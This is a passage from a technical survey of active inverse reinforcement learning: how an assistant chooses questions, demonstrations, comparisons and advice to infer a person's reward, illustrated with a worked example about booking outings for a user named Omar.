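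In 2023, Sehee Kweon, Himchan Hwang and Frank Park proposed a score for whole demonstrations:

score(s₀) = E[Σ H(a | s)]

The sum runs over the states the person is likely to visit after starting from s₀, and H(a | s) is the entropy of the assistant's prediction for the action in state s. The assistant therefore asks for demonstrations in which it is often unsure what the person will do.

A person's actions can be unpredictable even when the assistant knows exactly what they want. Bajgar and colleagues built a small map with a goal, three types of obstacle whose penalties the assistant had to learn, and a "jail" square that nobody can leave. All five actions have the same effect in jail, so a Boltzmann-rational person picks each with probability 0.2. The entropy of their choice is then 2.32 bits per step, the highest possible for five actions.

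The action-entropy method asked for a demonstration from the jail every time and learned nothing useful. Two methods based on information gain found the best policy within ten queries in all 16 test runs. On random maps without a jail, the action-entropy method still made little progress after about 50 queries, because it kept asking about squares with several equally good moves. An assistant using this method might keep asking Omar which of two identical ticket desks he would queue at.

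### Scoring a question by what the answer reveals

The ticket-desk question is useless because knowing Omar's reward would not help anyone predict the answer. Expected information gain (EIG) takes this into account by subtracting the uncertainty that would remain if the reward were known. For a demonstration τ from starting state s₀, Bajgar and colleagues define

Reward-EIG(s₀) = I(τ; r | s₀, D) = E[log p(τ | r, s₀) − log p(τ | s₀, D)]

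The expectation is over the rewards r in the posterior and the demonstrations each would produce. I is the mutual information, which equals the expected fall in the entropy of the reward posterior.

Suppose the assistant asks what Omar would do if only the large museum and the park were open. Averaging over A, B and C, it predicts the museum with probability 0.467, so its uncertainty about the answer is 0.997 bits. If it knew his reward, its uncertainty about the answer would average only 0.094 bits, because Omar would almost certainly choose the museum under A and the park under C. The expected gain is therefore 0.90 bits, out of the 1.28 bits of uncertainty in the posterior. For the ticket desks, both uncertainties are 1 bit, so the gain is zero.

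Reward-EIG suits reward learning, but an assistant that only has to choose well doesn't need to know the reward exactly. Once it is sure that Omar hates the large museum, it doesn't have to find out whether a visit is worth −20 or −40 to him.

### Asking only what could change the policy

Bajgar and colleagues considered an alternative, which is to seek information about the assistant's regret, but found that it can give questions no value even when the assistant is choosing badly. Suppose a safe action returns 0, while two others return 50 and −100 in an unknown order. Either risky action averages −25, so the assistant takes the safe one and loses exactly 50 compared with the best choice. Because the assistant already knows its regret, a question here would score zero.

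Their solution, PAC-EIG, compares the assistant's action in each state with every alternative:

R(s, a) = max{0, Q*(s, a) − Q*(s, π(s))}

This is the immediate regret, the value lost by taking the policy's action π(s) instead of a, assuming all later actions are optimal. In the example, each risky action is either 50 better than the safe one or no better, and a demonstration can show which. Immediate regret also solves the problem with Ruth's trains, because a mistake at the lake doesn't add to the regret at the station.

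PAC-EIG then sorts each R(s, a) into one of three classes:

| Class | Immediate regret |
|---|---|
| Correct | 0 |
| Approximately correct | Above 0 but below (1 − γ)ε |
| Not correct | (1 − γ)ε or more |

A query's score is its expected information gain about all these classes together. To estimate it, the assistant draws sets of Q-values from the posterior, classifies every state and action under each set, and compares the demonstrations that the different classifications predict. Learning that −20 is really −40 would not change any class, so it would not raise the PAC-EIG score.

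A variant multiplies each immediate regret by the expected number of times the policy will visit the state, with later visits discounted. This stops the assistant from asking about states it will rarely visit.

### A guarantee of trillions of questions

PAC stands for "probably approximately correct". A policy meets this standard if its regret is below ε with probability at least 1 − δ, according to the reward posterior. Bajgar and colleagues prove that an assistant using PAC-EIG will eventually find such a policy, the first guarantee of this kind for active IRL with demonstrators who make mistakes. The proof has three steps:

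1. A policy's total regret is at most 1/(1 − γ) times its largest immediate regret, so a policy that loses ε overall must lose at least (1 − γ)ε in some state. If no policy meets the standard, then at least one of the |S| states has a probability of δ/|S| or more of containing such a mistake.
2. While it is still asking, the assistant's working policy takes the action most likely to be best in each state. With |A| actions, this action is best with probability at least 1/|A|. In the state from step 1, it could therefore be either right or clearly wrong, and a Boltzmann-rational person would choose with different frequencies in the two cases. Seeing that person's choice provides at least a minimum amount of information on average.
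3. The assistant starts with a finite amount of uncertainty, and every query removes at least the minimum on average, so the process must end.

The minimum gain per query, in natural-logarithm units, is

δ(1 − e^(−β(1−γ)ε))² / (4|A|²(|A| − 1)³|S|)

and the initial uncertainty is at most log 3 × |S||A|(|A| − 1). Dividing the second by the first bounds the expected number of queries.

With 100 states, four actions, a discount rate of 0.9, a β of 4, and ε and δ both at 0.1, this bound is about 1.5 trillion queries, which would take 47,000 years at one a second. The bound is so large because the proof has to allow for the worst case, in which two actions differ in value by only 0.01 and the person picks the better one about 51% of the time. The proof also assumes that every query provides only the minimum information.

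Bajgar and colleagues tested the occupancy-weighted version on 16 random maps of 100 squares, with five actions, two possible starting points and simulated demonstrators. It met the same standard after about 50 queries, while the bound for these maps is about 9 trillion. The theorem covers the unweighted version, which did no better here than Reward-EIG or the risk score, so the weighting accounts for the improvement. On smaller maps where a trip could start from any square, Reward-EIG, the PAC scores and the risk score performed about equally well.

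In practice, the theorem is useful mainly because it rules out getting stuck the way the action-entropy method did in the jail. Like the percentile bound on regret, the guarantee relies on the assistant's own posterior, so it does not protect against a wrong model of Omar.

The researchers found AVRIL's uncertainty estimates too unreliable for choosing queries, so they used MCMC sampling, which took between five seconds and five minutes per query. QVIRL might shorten this delay.

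### Choosing the surroundings

Choosing the starting state can't remove the ambiguity that potential shaping causes, such as whether Ruth likes the lake or the train ride. Seeing her choose in different surroundings can help. *Toward Information Theoretic Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) therefore lets a query specify an environment, and scores each query by how much information about the reward it is expected to provide.

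In *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026) study which environments an assistant should choose for demonstrations so that the inferred reward will work in all of them. The assistant can choose from a fixed set of environments in which the person's reward is the same but actions have different effects. For example, a robotics laboratory can easily change an object's friction or weight, but each demonstration takes a skilled operator's time.

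The method assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of known features. For each environment P, it computes a matrix H_P that describes how strongly the best policy there responds to changes in the weights. If changing a weight has no effect on behaviour, no number of demonstrations in that environment can reveal it. The assistant adds up the matrices of the environments it has already used to get H_k, and scores each candidate by

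g(P) = ‖H_k^(−1/2) H_P H_k^(−1/2)‖

With only one unknown weight, the score is the information available in P divided by the information collected so far. With many weights, the score is high when P depends on an aspect of the reward that earlier demonstrations left unclear. Mistakes about that aspect would also do the most harm in P, so a high score means both that the reward may transfer badly to P and that P is a good place to ask next.

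The assistant first cycles through all the environments, because it needs a rough estimate of the reward before the scores are reliable. Villin and colleagues prove that the assistant's largest loss in any available environment then shrinks in proportion to 1/n, apart from logarithmic factors, where n is the number of demonstrations. This rate doesn't depend on the number of environments. If the assistant keeps cycling instead, their analysis gives a loss that grows with the number of environments, since it may use most of its queries on environments where it learns nothing new.

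The largest reduction in demonstrations came in tests with 100 mazes and simulated demonstrators. An assistant that chose its mazes did as well after 20 demonstrations as one that took the mazes in turn did after 100. However, the assistant that chose its mazes skipped the initial cycle, so the theorem doesn't cover it. With the initial cycle, it caught up after about 60 demonstrations.

The researchers also tested how well the rewards worked in 1,000 environments the assistant had never seen. The table gives the largest loss, multiplied by 100, after 100 demonstrations on sets of ten training environments.

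| How the assistant chose environments | All training environments about equally different | Some similar, some very different |
|---|---|---|
| By score, without the initial cycle | 2.9 | 12.6 |
| By score, after the initial cycle | 2.9 | 13.6 |
| Earlier environment-design method | 3.3 | 16.5 |
| In turn | 3.2 | 19.6 |
| Always the same one | 18.2 | 24.4 |

Using several environments helps, but choosing among them carefully makes a large difference only when some are redundant. The assistant often chose mazes with no route to any goal. A simulated person in such a maze wanders at random, which shows that all the reachable squares are equally good. A real person would probably give up, so this result may not carry over to real people.

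### Asking which of two outcomes is better

Sadigh, Dragan and colleagues (2017) point out in *Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions* that people find it hard to guide a robot arm with many joints or to demonstrate an aggressive driving manoeuvre, and that they also struggle to give such behaviour a numerical score. The researchers therefore ask people to compare two examples of behaviour.

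The usual likelihood for the answer is the Bradley–Terry model:

P(first preferred | R) = exp(βR(ξ₁)) / (exp(βR(ξ₁)) + exp(βR(ξ₂)))

where ξ₁ and ξ₂ are the two examples and R(ξ) is the total reward of each. This is the Boltzmann model again, applied to whole courses of behaviour instead of single actions. For Omar's one-step outings, comparing two options amounts to choosing between them.

Sadigh and colleagues choose the comparison that removes the most "volume" from the set of possible rewards. In the Bayesian update for an answer q, the total before rescaling falls from 1 to P(q), the probability that the assistant gave to that answer. The expected removal is therefore

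volume removal = Σ P(q) × (1 − P(q))

This formula has the same weakness as action entropy. It measures how unpredictable the answer is, whether or not knowing the reward would help predict it. *Learning reward functions from diverse sources of human feedback* (Bıyık, Losey and colleagues, 2021) proves that a comparison between two identical options gets the highest possible score. The table shows the scores for Omar.

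| Question for Omar | Volume removal | Expected information gain (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| Small museum or park? | 0.279 | 0.12 |
| Large museum or small museum? | 0.494 | 0.68 |
| Large museum or park? | 0.498 | 0.90 |
| Small museum or the same small museum? | 0.500 | 0 |

The best real question asks Omar to choose between the large museum and the park, even though the assistant is unlikely to book the park. If A is true, Omar prefers the large museum to the park by 8 points but to the small museum by only 4, so he is less likely to answer wrongly when the alternative is the park. Offering all three outings at once would yield 0.79 bits, less than offering only the large museum and the park.

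*Asking Easy Questions* (2019) explains that information gain tends to produce questions people can answer because its formula subtracts the person's own uncertainty about how to answer. An assistant learning how fast a car should merge could split the possible speeds in half by offering 24.9 and 25.1 miles per hour, but nobody could tell those apart. Information gain is higher when different people would choose confidently between the options.

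Bıyık and colleagues tested this with people. Fifteen participants answered questions about simulated driving and throwing, and 12 answered questions about a physical robot arm. In each task, each person answered 15 comparison questions chosen by volume removal and 15 chosen by information gain, in random order. Participants rated the information-gain questions significantly easier in all three tasks. In the driving and throwing tasks, they also preferred the behaviour that the robot learned from their answers to the information-gain questions.

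### Demonstrations first, comparisons second

The answer to a two-way comparison carries at most one bit of information, fewer than a demonstration can carry, but a comparison can isolate a detail that demonstrations leave unclear. DemPref, a method from Bıyık and colleagues, starts with one or more demonstrations and then asks for comparisons. It stops when even the best remaining question would burden the person more than its expected information justifies.

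They argue that the demonstration should come first because a demonstration the assistant didn't choose gives the same information whenever it arrives, while the assistant can choose better comparisons after seeing it. In simulations, putting the demonstration first was consistently better, but only slightly. Including a demonstration mattered more than its position. Ten comparisons after one demonstration taught the program as much as 30 comparisons alone in simulated driving, 35 in landing a spacecraft, and 20 in moving a robot arm.

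Extra demonstrations didn't always help. On the robot arm, starting with three gave worse results than starting with one, because good demonstrations are hard to produce there and poor ones shift the posterior away from the true reward.

In a further study, 15 people taught a physical robot arm to reach a target without hitting an obstacle. They each used two methods, Bayesian IRL with five demonstrations and DemPref with one demonstration and 15 comparisons. Participants said that the robot did the task better after DemPref and that they would rather use DemPref again. After Bayesian IRL, the robot sometimes didn't reach for the target at all, because the reward it had learned gave too much weight to avoiding the obstacle.

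This study used volume removal, so it doesn't show how well the combination works with information gain. Participants didn't find DemPref easier to use. Several complained about waiting around 45 seconds for each comparison, and one had trouble understanding the point of the questions.

### Asking about what the teacher neglected

Starting with demonstrations can mislead the assistant if the teacher was focused on only part of the task. Someone teaching a robot to carry coffee may keep the mug away from a laptop but forget to keep it away from people. The robot could then infer with high confidence that distance from people doesn't matter, and it would have to correct this error before its questions became useful.

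Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Asking Smarter Questions*, correct the posterior before asking anything. They build on an earlier method that sorts features into three groups according to how the person taught them. The robot then edits a Gaussian approximation of its posterior:

| Feature | Example | New distribution over its weight |
|---|---|---|
| Taught well | Distance from the laptop | Keeps what the demonstrations showed |
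| Neglected | Distance from a person | Flat, so that any value is still possible |
| Irrelevant | Distance from an apple | Concentrated near zero |

A language model uses a description of the task to estimate which features are irrelevant. Most of the remaining uncertainty is then about the neglected features, so comparisons whose options differ in those features score higher on ordinary information gain. The robot can also tell the person which feature it is unsure about and ask them to focus on it.

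In simulation, the corrected prior improved the reward of the robot's chosen behaviour after five comparisons by an average of 13.0% over standard information-gain queries. The largest improvement in any setting was 30.8%, after four comparisons.

Merker and colleagues then ran a study with 12 people, who answered ten comparisons per task under each of four conditions. The corrected prior and the explanations each significantly improved the inferred reward, and together they helped more than their separate effects would suggest. Explanations also made the questions easier to answer, although participants' rankings showed no significant preference for having them.

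These conditions were favourable, because the researchers gave the robot the correct grouping of features. They also told participants what the robot should achieve, so the study tested how well people could communicate an assigned goal, not whether the method could infer what they personally wanted.

Explanations can also narrow the answers too much. If Omar's assistant asks him to think only about crowds, his answers won't show how much crowding he would accept for a better museum. In simulations with one neglected feature, explanations helped at first, but performance declined with more comparisons. One participant in the study preferred to balance the features without guidance.

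### When the assistant cannot predict the options

So far, the assistant has been able to describe each option accurately before asking about it. It can't do this with assistive devices such as exoskeletons, because a new control setting may change a wearer's effort or walking pattern in a way that depends on their body. The wearer has to try the setting before anyone knows what it does. *Simultaneous Forward and Inverse Human-in-the-Loop Optimization* (Park and Collins, 2026) therefore learns two models together, one that predicts the outcomes of a setting and one that infers how much the wearer values those outcomes.

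Ordinary information gain can select a comparison that looks informative only because the predicted outcomes are wrong. Park and Collins propose a score called boundary lookahead:

1. The assistant collects settings whose comparison with the current one is still hard to call. These lie near the boundary between what the wearer would prefer and what they would reject.
2. For each setting it might try next, it predicts the possible outcomes and answers, and updates both models as if they had happened.
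3. It measures how much those updates would reduce the uncertainty about preferences across the whole collection, and tries the setting with the largest expected reduction.

A setting can therefore score well by revealing what the wearer likes, by improving the predictions needed for later questions, or both. Park and Collins tested the score on 30 simulated users whose rewards depended on eight outcomes. They counted how many comparisons the model needed to reduce its error rate to 10% when predicting preferences on a test set that included many close calls.

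| How the assistant chose settings | Comparisons needed |
|---|---|
| Boundary lookahead | 413 |
| Mutual information | 563 |
| At random | 958 |

Answering 413 comparisons would still take almost 14 hours at two minutes each, the time the researchers assume. The assistant needs about 50 comparisons if it only has to predict clear preferences. With the largest number of outcomes the researchers tried, mutual information did worse than random choice, while boundary lookahead kept its advantage.

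The method has not yet been tested on people. In the simulations, leaving out an outcome the wearer cared about increased the error sharply, whereas adding irrelevant outcomes did only modest harm. Park and Collins therefore advise keeping any outcome that might plausibly matter to the wearer, even if that requires some extra comparisons.

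## How can advice and corrections from the person change the distribution?

So far, Omar has only been able to answer the assistant's questions. But he may already know what it most needs to learn, such as that he can't bear crowds, and he could tell it in a single remark what it would never learn from his museum visits. To use such a remark, the assistant needs a rule for converting it into evidence about his reward.

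### Advice as a constraint

Kunapuli, Odom and colleagues (2013), in *Guiding Autonomous Agents to Better Behaviors through Human Advice*, treat advice as a constraint on the reward. One person demonstrates the task, perhaps badly, and an expert (possibly the same person) lists actions or states to prefer and to avoid. For actions in a given state, the constraint is

lowest Q-value of a preferred action − highest Q-value of an avoided action ≥ ζ + δ

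The algorithm maximizes the margin ζ. The adviser sets δ, which is positive for a firm demand and negative for a hint that the algorithm may override. Advice about states works the same way, with state values in place of Q-values. A linear program combines these constraints with those of Ng and Russell's algorithm, and two weights determine how much the demonstrations and the advice each count.

The program returns a single reward function, but the same constraint could also delete candidates from a posterior. Suppose Omar advises the assistant to prefer the small museum to the large one. Candidate A violates this constraint and is removed. If δ is zero, B remains because it gives both museums the same value, and the probabilities of A, B and C change from 0.468, 0.063 and 0.468 to 0, 0.119 and 0.881. If δ is positive, B is removed too and the assistant becomes certain of C. In both cases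 A has probability zero, so later evidence cannot restore it, even if Omar misspoke.

Kunapuli and colleagues first tried an extreme case, in which the demonstrator moved at random across a map of 100 squares. Without advice, the algorithm could only return a reward of zero everywhere. Nine pieces of advice, one for each square on the diagonal leading to the goal, were enough to produce a usable reward. They then tested the algorithm on four simulated tasks with noisy demonstrations.

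| Task | States | Pieces of action advice | Pieces of state advice | Effect of advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crossing a map with deadly pits | 25 | 8 | 2 | Near-optimal behaviour, against at most 50% success without advice |
| Sailing across a lake | 51 | 23 | 3 | Good behaviour from fewer demonstrations |
| Controlling two sets of traffic lights | 256 | 45 | 2 | Shorter waits |
| Driving on a motorway | 400 | 37 | 2 | Longer distances |

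State advice worked better than action advice in three of the four tasks, with driving the exception. It also took fewer statements, although one statement can cover a large part of the map.

Advice helped most in states that the demonstrator never visited. Someone who always avoids the pits never shows the learner what to do beside one, but can easily tell it to keep away. When the researchers corrupted the advice for a tenth of the states, missing advice did less damage than wrong advice because good demonstrations could fill the gaps.

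### Asking for advice about many states at once

An expert who has to write all the advice in advance may not know what the learner is missing, and may spend time on points that the demonstrations already make clear. Odom and Natarajan (2016), in *Active Advice Seeking for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, therefore let the learner choose where to ask:

1. It groups together states in which the demonstrator behaved similarly.
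2. It scores each state by a weighted average of two entropies, that of the demonstrated actions and that of the policy it has learned so far.
3. It asks about the group with the highest average score. The adviser names preferred and avoided actions for the whole group.
4. It adds the advice as constraints, learns a new reward and returns to step 2 until it has used up its questions.

A learner driver, for example, could ask about all yellow lights instead of one particular light. The adviser might prefer braking and rule out accelerating, but say nothing about steering because the car may be about to turn. Grouping similar situations also suits systematic mistakes, since a driver who rolls through one stop sign probably rolls through most of them.

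Odom and Natarajan reused the pit, sailing and traffic tasks, with demonstrators who made systematic mistakes. In all three, advice about groups of states gave better results than demonstrations alone, advice about single states or advice about randomly chosen states, and it needed fewer questions. They then taught a real drone to fly through three waypoints from demonstrations that were wrong 40% of the time, and advice again made it more reliable.

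A state in the wrong group gets the wrong advice. The automatic grouping placed 94% of states with others that needed the same action in the pit task and 91% in sailing, but only 70% in traffic. The researchers also simulated an adviser who was always right. Another weakness is that advice doesn't change the entropy of the demonstrated actions, so the learner, like the action-entropy method in the jail, could waste questions on states where the choice makes no difference.

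### Marking the stages of a task

A person can also give advice about the structure of a task. In *Human-Interactive Subgoal Supervision for Efficient Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Pan and Shen, 2018), the person gives one or two full demonstrations and marks subgoals, the states that almost every successful route passes through, such as a doorway between two rooms. The agent then attempts each stage between subgoals in turn. If it takes more than a set number of steps beyond the minimum (5 for easy tasks and 20 for hard ones), the person demonstrates only that stage. The agent also learns from its failures by favouring rewards that lead to different behaviour.

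Pan and Shen tested this on three maps and a car-parking task with about 5,000 states. In the parking task, the agent came close to the best possible performance with fewer demonstrated steps than three alternatives: learning from complete demonstrations collected in advance, asking for a complete demonstration after each failure, and using randomly placed subgoals. On the largest map, asking for complete demonstrations worked slightly better at first. A route-finding program generated the demonstrations, so the tests didn't measure how much effort the method would save a real teacher.

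The extra demonstrations raise the inferred reward of the subgoals, because the underlying IRL method gives higher rewards to states that appear more often. This helps the agent find the doorway, but the doorway is only useful as a way to get somewhere else. As with the shaped reward for Ruth's train ride, the inferred reward could mislead the agent if the layout changed.

### Feedback as a choice from a set of options

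Each of these methods needs its own rule for handling what the person provides. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, propose one formula for many kinds of feedback. They treat whatever the person does as a noisy choice from a set of options C, which is often implicit:

P(c | R, C) = exp(β × R(c)) / Σ exp(β × R(c′))

R(c) is the average reward of the robot behaviour that option c represents, and the sum runs over every option in C. When C contains only two options, this is the Bradley–Terry model for comparisons. For other kinds of feedback, the designer has to decide what the person could have done instead and which behaviour each option represents.

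| What the person does | What else they could have done | Behaviour the chosen option stands for |
|---|---|---|
| Pushes a robot arm aside | Pushed it differently | The planned path, bent smoothly through the new position |
| Switches the robot off | Left it running | Staying still from then on |
| Gives an instruction | Given a different one | Any behaviour that fits the words, all equally likely |
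| Punishes the robot | Rewarded it | What the person had expected the robot to do |
| Leaves a carpet untrodden | Left the room in another state | Any past behaviour that would leave the room like this |

Suppose the assistant books the large museum and Omar, who can either cancel or do nothing, cancels. He then stays at home, which is worth 0 to him under every candidate. With β at 0.5, the probability of cancelling is 0.007 under A, 0.27 under B and almost 1 under C. The posterior becomes 0.006 for A, 0.035 for B and 0.959 for C, so one cancellation leaves little doubt about how Omar feels about crowds.

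What a person leaves out of an instruction is also informative. Suppose Omar can say either "a museum" or "somewhere without crowds", and the assistant will pick at random among the outings that fit. He says "a museum". Taken literally, this does not distinguish A from C, because he likes the small museum under both. But under C, asking for a museum would risk a visit worth −20, so he would almost certainly have mentioned crowds. The formula raises the probability of A to 0.956 and lowers that of C to 0.004. This inference, which linguists call pragmatic reasoning, depends on Omar having considered the other phrase.

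If several pieces of feedback are independent given the reward, the assistant can combine them by multiplying their likelihoods. Jeon and colleagues point out that when the person can choose the type of feedback, this ignores what the choice reveals about the reward. In one simulation, a robot was heading for lava and every available correction also led through lava, so the person switched it off. A robot that took the rejected corrections into account became more confident that lava was bad. But when the simulated person had picked the type of feedback at random, assuming that the choice was deliberate increased regret.

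They also give a reason for using the Boltzmann formula. If all we know is how far a person's choices fall short of the best option on average, the Boltzmann distribution is the one that adds no further assumptions. But the set of options the person is implicitly choosing from is also an assumption, and it can be wrong.

### When the assistant assumes the wrong options

*Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2021) gives the example of a shopper who buys an expensive packet of peanuts because its bright wrapping makes it the only one they notice. A robot that thinks the shopper also considered a cheaper, larger packet will infer that they prefer bright wrapping, high prices and fewer peanuts.

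The same mistake can affect corrections. The assistant twice proposes the large museum, and each time Omar changes the booking to the park. The app's editing screen offers him only those two outings. The table shows the posterior after both corrections, under three assumptions about which outings the screen offers.

| Assumed options | A: likes museums and crowds don't matter | B: prefers parks | C: likes museums but not crowds | Next booking |
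|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large museum and park (correct) | Below 0.001 | 0.095 | 0.905 | Small museum |
| All three outings | 0.003 | 0.853 | 0.145 | Park |
| Small museum and park | 0.106 | 0.787 | 0.106 | Park |

If C is true, both wrong assumptions cost Omar 4 points, because he chose the park only to escape the crowd.

Freedman and colleagues measured how much these errors hurt the robot's performance on four simulated maps with patches of lava. For each kind of error, they drew six pairs of real and assumed option sets per map. They calculated regret by comparing the robot's performance with that of a robot that knew the real options, so negative regret means the error happened to help.

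| Error in the assumed options | Did the person have the best option? | Average regret |
|---|---|---|
| Some missing | Yes | 0.04 |
| Some added | Yes | −0.04 |
| Some missing and some added | Yes | −0.001 |
| Some added | No | 0.23 |
| Some missing and some added | No | 2.06 |

The median regret was zero for every kind of error because most errors left the robot's best policy unchanged. The first two averages cancel exactly, which follows from a theorem. If the person would choose the same thing from either set, and each set is equally likely to be the real one, then for every harmful mix-up, the reverse mix-up helps by the same amount.

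The largest regret, 24.7, came from the last kind of error. The person had only poor options and chose the least bad, but the robot assumed a set of options that contained nothing worse than that choice. The robot can then conclude that the person wants long routes and plenty of lava, when the person wants the opposite.

Freedman and colleagues suggest assuming a large set of options, which makes this worst kind of error less likely. That would not have helped Omar's assistant, which assumed too large a set in the second row. They also suggest checking the options with the person, which would have prevented that mistake.

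### Combining instructions with actions

People often give instructions that make sense only if you know what they are doing. In *Pragmatic Instruction Following and Goal Assistance via Cooperative Language-Guided Inverse Planning* (Zhi-Xuan, Ying and colleagues, 2024), someone asks for "the red key" when there are several red keys, and an assistant called CLIPS infers their goal from both their words and their movements.

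CLIPS assumes that the person has a joint plan for both of them, follows it with Boltzmann-rational actions and sometimes puts a few of its steps into words. For each possible goal, it works out such a plan and lists the commands that could summarise it. A language model then estimates how likely the person's actual words are for each command. The posterior is

P(goal, plan | record) ∝ prior × Π P(words | plan) × P(person's action | plan)

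The product runs over time steps. The formula leaves out the assistant's own actions because the assistant chose them. If it counted them as evidence, it could infer from its own inaction that the person's goal requires no help. Once it has the distribution over goals, the assistant takes the action with the lowest expected cost across all of them, so it may fetch the key that opens a door on the person's route.

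Zhi-Xuan and colleagues tested CLIPS on a puzzle with locked doors and four possible gems to collect, and on household tasks with 6 to 12 possible goals. In one household task, the person puts three plates on the table and asks for the forks and knives, and the assistant has to infer how many. CLIPS identified goals more accurately and gave more useful help than methods that used only the person's words or only their actions. It also did better than GPT-4V, a 2023 model that reads text and images, though that comparison is now out of date. Its inferences closely matched those of human raters. With so few possible goals, CLIPS could evaluate every one, which an assistant in open conversation can't do.

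*Flexible Agent Alignment with Goal Inference from Open-Ended Dialog* (Ma, Qu and colleagues, 2025) addresses that harder case. Someone planning a cake might start with "buy cake ingredients", then specify a vanilla cake for 12, and add "no dairy" only when asked. The paper's framework extends the assistance game, in which a person and an assistant share a reward that only the person knows. It replaces the fixed reward with a set of goals written in plain language that can grow and shrink during the conversation.

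The GOOD method uses a language model to propose sets of goals, discard unlikely ones and judge which of two sets better fits the conversation. The better set gets two winning points and the other gets two losing points. If both sets seem likely, each gets one winning point, and if both seem unlikely, each gets one losing point. A set with α winning points and β losing points (β here is not the rationality parameter) has an estimated win rate of α / (α + β), with a variance from the Beta distribution. For example, four wins and one loss give α = 8 and β = 2, so the rate is 0.8 and the variance is about 0.015. GOOD acts on sets with a high rate and a low variance, and can ask about the rest.

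Ma and colleagues tested GOOD with simulated users in grocery shopping, household robotics and coding, for up to 30 rounds of conversation. It matched the users' wishes better than assistants without an explicit list of goals did. A language model graded the results, and the researchers checked the grades against human evaluations. People can read and correct the goals more easily than a list of numerical weights. But several competing sets of goals can have high win rates at once, so a win rate of 0.8 does not mean an 80% probability that the goals are right. Asking the same model for more judgements can lower the variance without adding any evidence from the user.

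### Learning how far to trust an adviser

Some advisers are unreliable from the start, and others become less reliable as they tire. In *Learning to Trust* (Asmar and Kochenderfer, 2025), an agent infers its adviser's reliability during the task. The probability of a suggestion follows the Boltzmann formula, applied to the suggested action's Q-value, with λ in place of β. The agent considers five values of λ (0, 1, 2, 5 and 10, where 0 means random suggestions) and treats the true value as a hidden part of the state. This makes the problem a partially observable MDP (POMDP), in which the agent plans from a probability distribution over what it can't observe. Each suggestion updates the agent's beliefs about both the world and the adviser.

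One test was a game of tag in which the agent couldn't see its opponent but the adviser could. The table shows the average score per round when the agent received a suggestion at every step.

| Agent | Poor adviser (λ = 1) | Fair adviser (λ = 2) | Good adviser (λ = 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gets no suggestions | −10.7 | −10.7 | −10.7 |
| Takes suggestions at face value | −13.7 | −7.7 | −3.3 |
| Assumes the adviser is good | −9.7 | −5.1 | −2.8 |
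| Infers the adviser's reliability | −8.0 | −5.0 | −2.8 |

In a second version, the agent had to use a turn to ask for each suggestion. With a random adviser, the agent that inferred the adviser's reliability soon stopped asking, averaging 0.33 requests per round, while the agent that assumed a good adviser averaged 21.6.

The agent can also allow for changes in the adviser's reliability. Asmar and Kochenderfer changed it at set intervals. When good advice turned bad, an agent that assumed a 5% chance of change at each step recovered faster than one that assumed no change. However, the first agent loses most of its information about the adviser within about 33 steps, roughly one round. With a random adviser, it kept asking 5.8 times per round.

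Caution lowered the score in another test, where the agent collected rocks of uncertain value and lost 1 point for each suggestion it requested. The agent that inferred the adviser's reliability never asked, even when the adviser was excellent, because it did not expect the first suggestion to be worth the lost point. It therefore never found out how good the adviser was. An agent that assumed a good adviser asked 2.7 times per round and scored 11.8, compared with 10.2 without advice.

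In all these tests, the agent already knew the reward, so it could judge a suggestion by its Q-value. Omar's assistant doesn't know the reward, and the Boltzmann model doesn't let it distinguish careless advice from weak preferences.

### Handing dangerous choices to the adviser

*Delegative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2017) takes the adviser's reliability as given and has the agent learn the reward. The agent starts out knowing neither the reward nor how the world works. At any step it can act or let the adviser, who knows both, choose the action. The option to delegate matters when the world contains traps, which are actions that do lasting damage. Without an adviser, the agent may fall into a trap if it explores freely, or do nothing useful if it avoids every untried action.

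The theorem assumes that the truth is among the agent's hypotheses and that the adviser makes costly mistakes much less often than cheap ones. It guarantees that an agent with a long enough planning horizon will get almost all the reward that is possible. The adviser's rationality, β, must grow faster than t^(2/3), where t is the length of the horizon. A rough version of the argument, with the total possible reward scaled to 1, explains the exponent:

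1. The agent acts alone when its expected loss is below 1 / (β × t^(1/3)). Over t steps, these losses add up to at most about t^(2/3) / β.
2. It delegates on at most about t^(2/3) steps. The adviser's mistakes cost about 1/β each time, which also gives t^(2/3) / β.
3. Both totals approach zero only if β grows faster than t^(2/3).

Ignoring constant factors, the agent would delegate about 100 times in 1,000 steps and 10,000 times in a million, so the share of delegated steps falls from 10% to 1%.

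In one of Kosoy's examples, the first of three actions is a trap that ends all future reward, the second earns 0 and the third earns 1. The adviser may choose the third only slightly more often than the second, and so would earn only about half the possible reward by acting alone. The agent watches which action the adviser picks most often and takes it from then on, so it earns nearly all the possible reward. But the adviser's chance of choosing the trap must shrink faster than exp(−t^(2/3)), which is already about 10⁻⁴⁴ at 1,000 steps. No human adviser is that reliable. When actions have no lasting consequences, as with Omar's outings, an ordinary Boltzmann-rational adviser does meet the condition.

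The theorem also covers advisers who can be corrupted, for example by an agent that manipulates them or someone who tampers with their messages. It assumes that the agent can avoid corruption for a long time without losing much reward, and that an adviser who hasn't yet been corrupted acts as if corruption would lead to the worst possible behaviour. Kosoy calls the assumptions about the adviser "unrealistically strong". If the adviser has only beliefs about how the world works, a further result guarantees that the agent will do about as well as anyone could with those beliefs. An adviser who doesn't know about a trap can therefore still lead the agent into it.

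## What changes when the assistant learns while it helps?

In most of the methods so far, the assistant first infers Omar's reward from his choices, answers or advice, and then acts on its estimate. *Learning to Interactively Learn and Assist* points out that people often give their demonstrations before training begins, when they know least about what the assistant needs. An assistant that stops learning once it starts to help also misses what it could learn from the person's later behaviour. The alternative is a single policy that learns and helps at the same time.

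### The reward as a hidden state

An assistant of this kind can plan with a POMDP in which the hidden part of the state is the person's reward. This assistance POMDP has these parts:

- The state is the visible situation s together with the person's reward θ, which stays the same throughout.
- The actions are whatever the assistant can do, including nothing.
- The observations are the person's actions. A model of the person, π(a | s, θ), gives the probability of each one.
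- The reward is the person's own.

After each of the person's actions, the assistant updates its belief b, which is its current reward posterior:

b′(θ) ∝ b(θ) × π(a | s, θ)

This is Bayesian IRL, one action at a time. The planning is what changes. The value of being in situation s with belief b is

V(s, b) = max E[r + γ V(s′, b′)]

where the maximum is over the assistant's actions. Because the later belief b′ appears on the right-hand side, an action can score well by leading to better information. The mean-reward policy is optimal only when b will never change.

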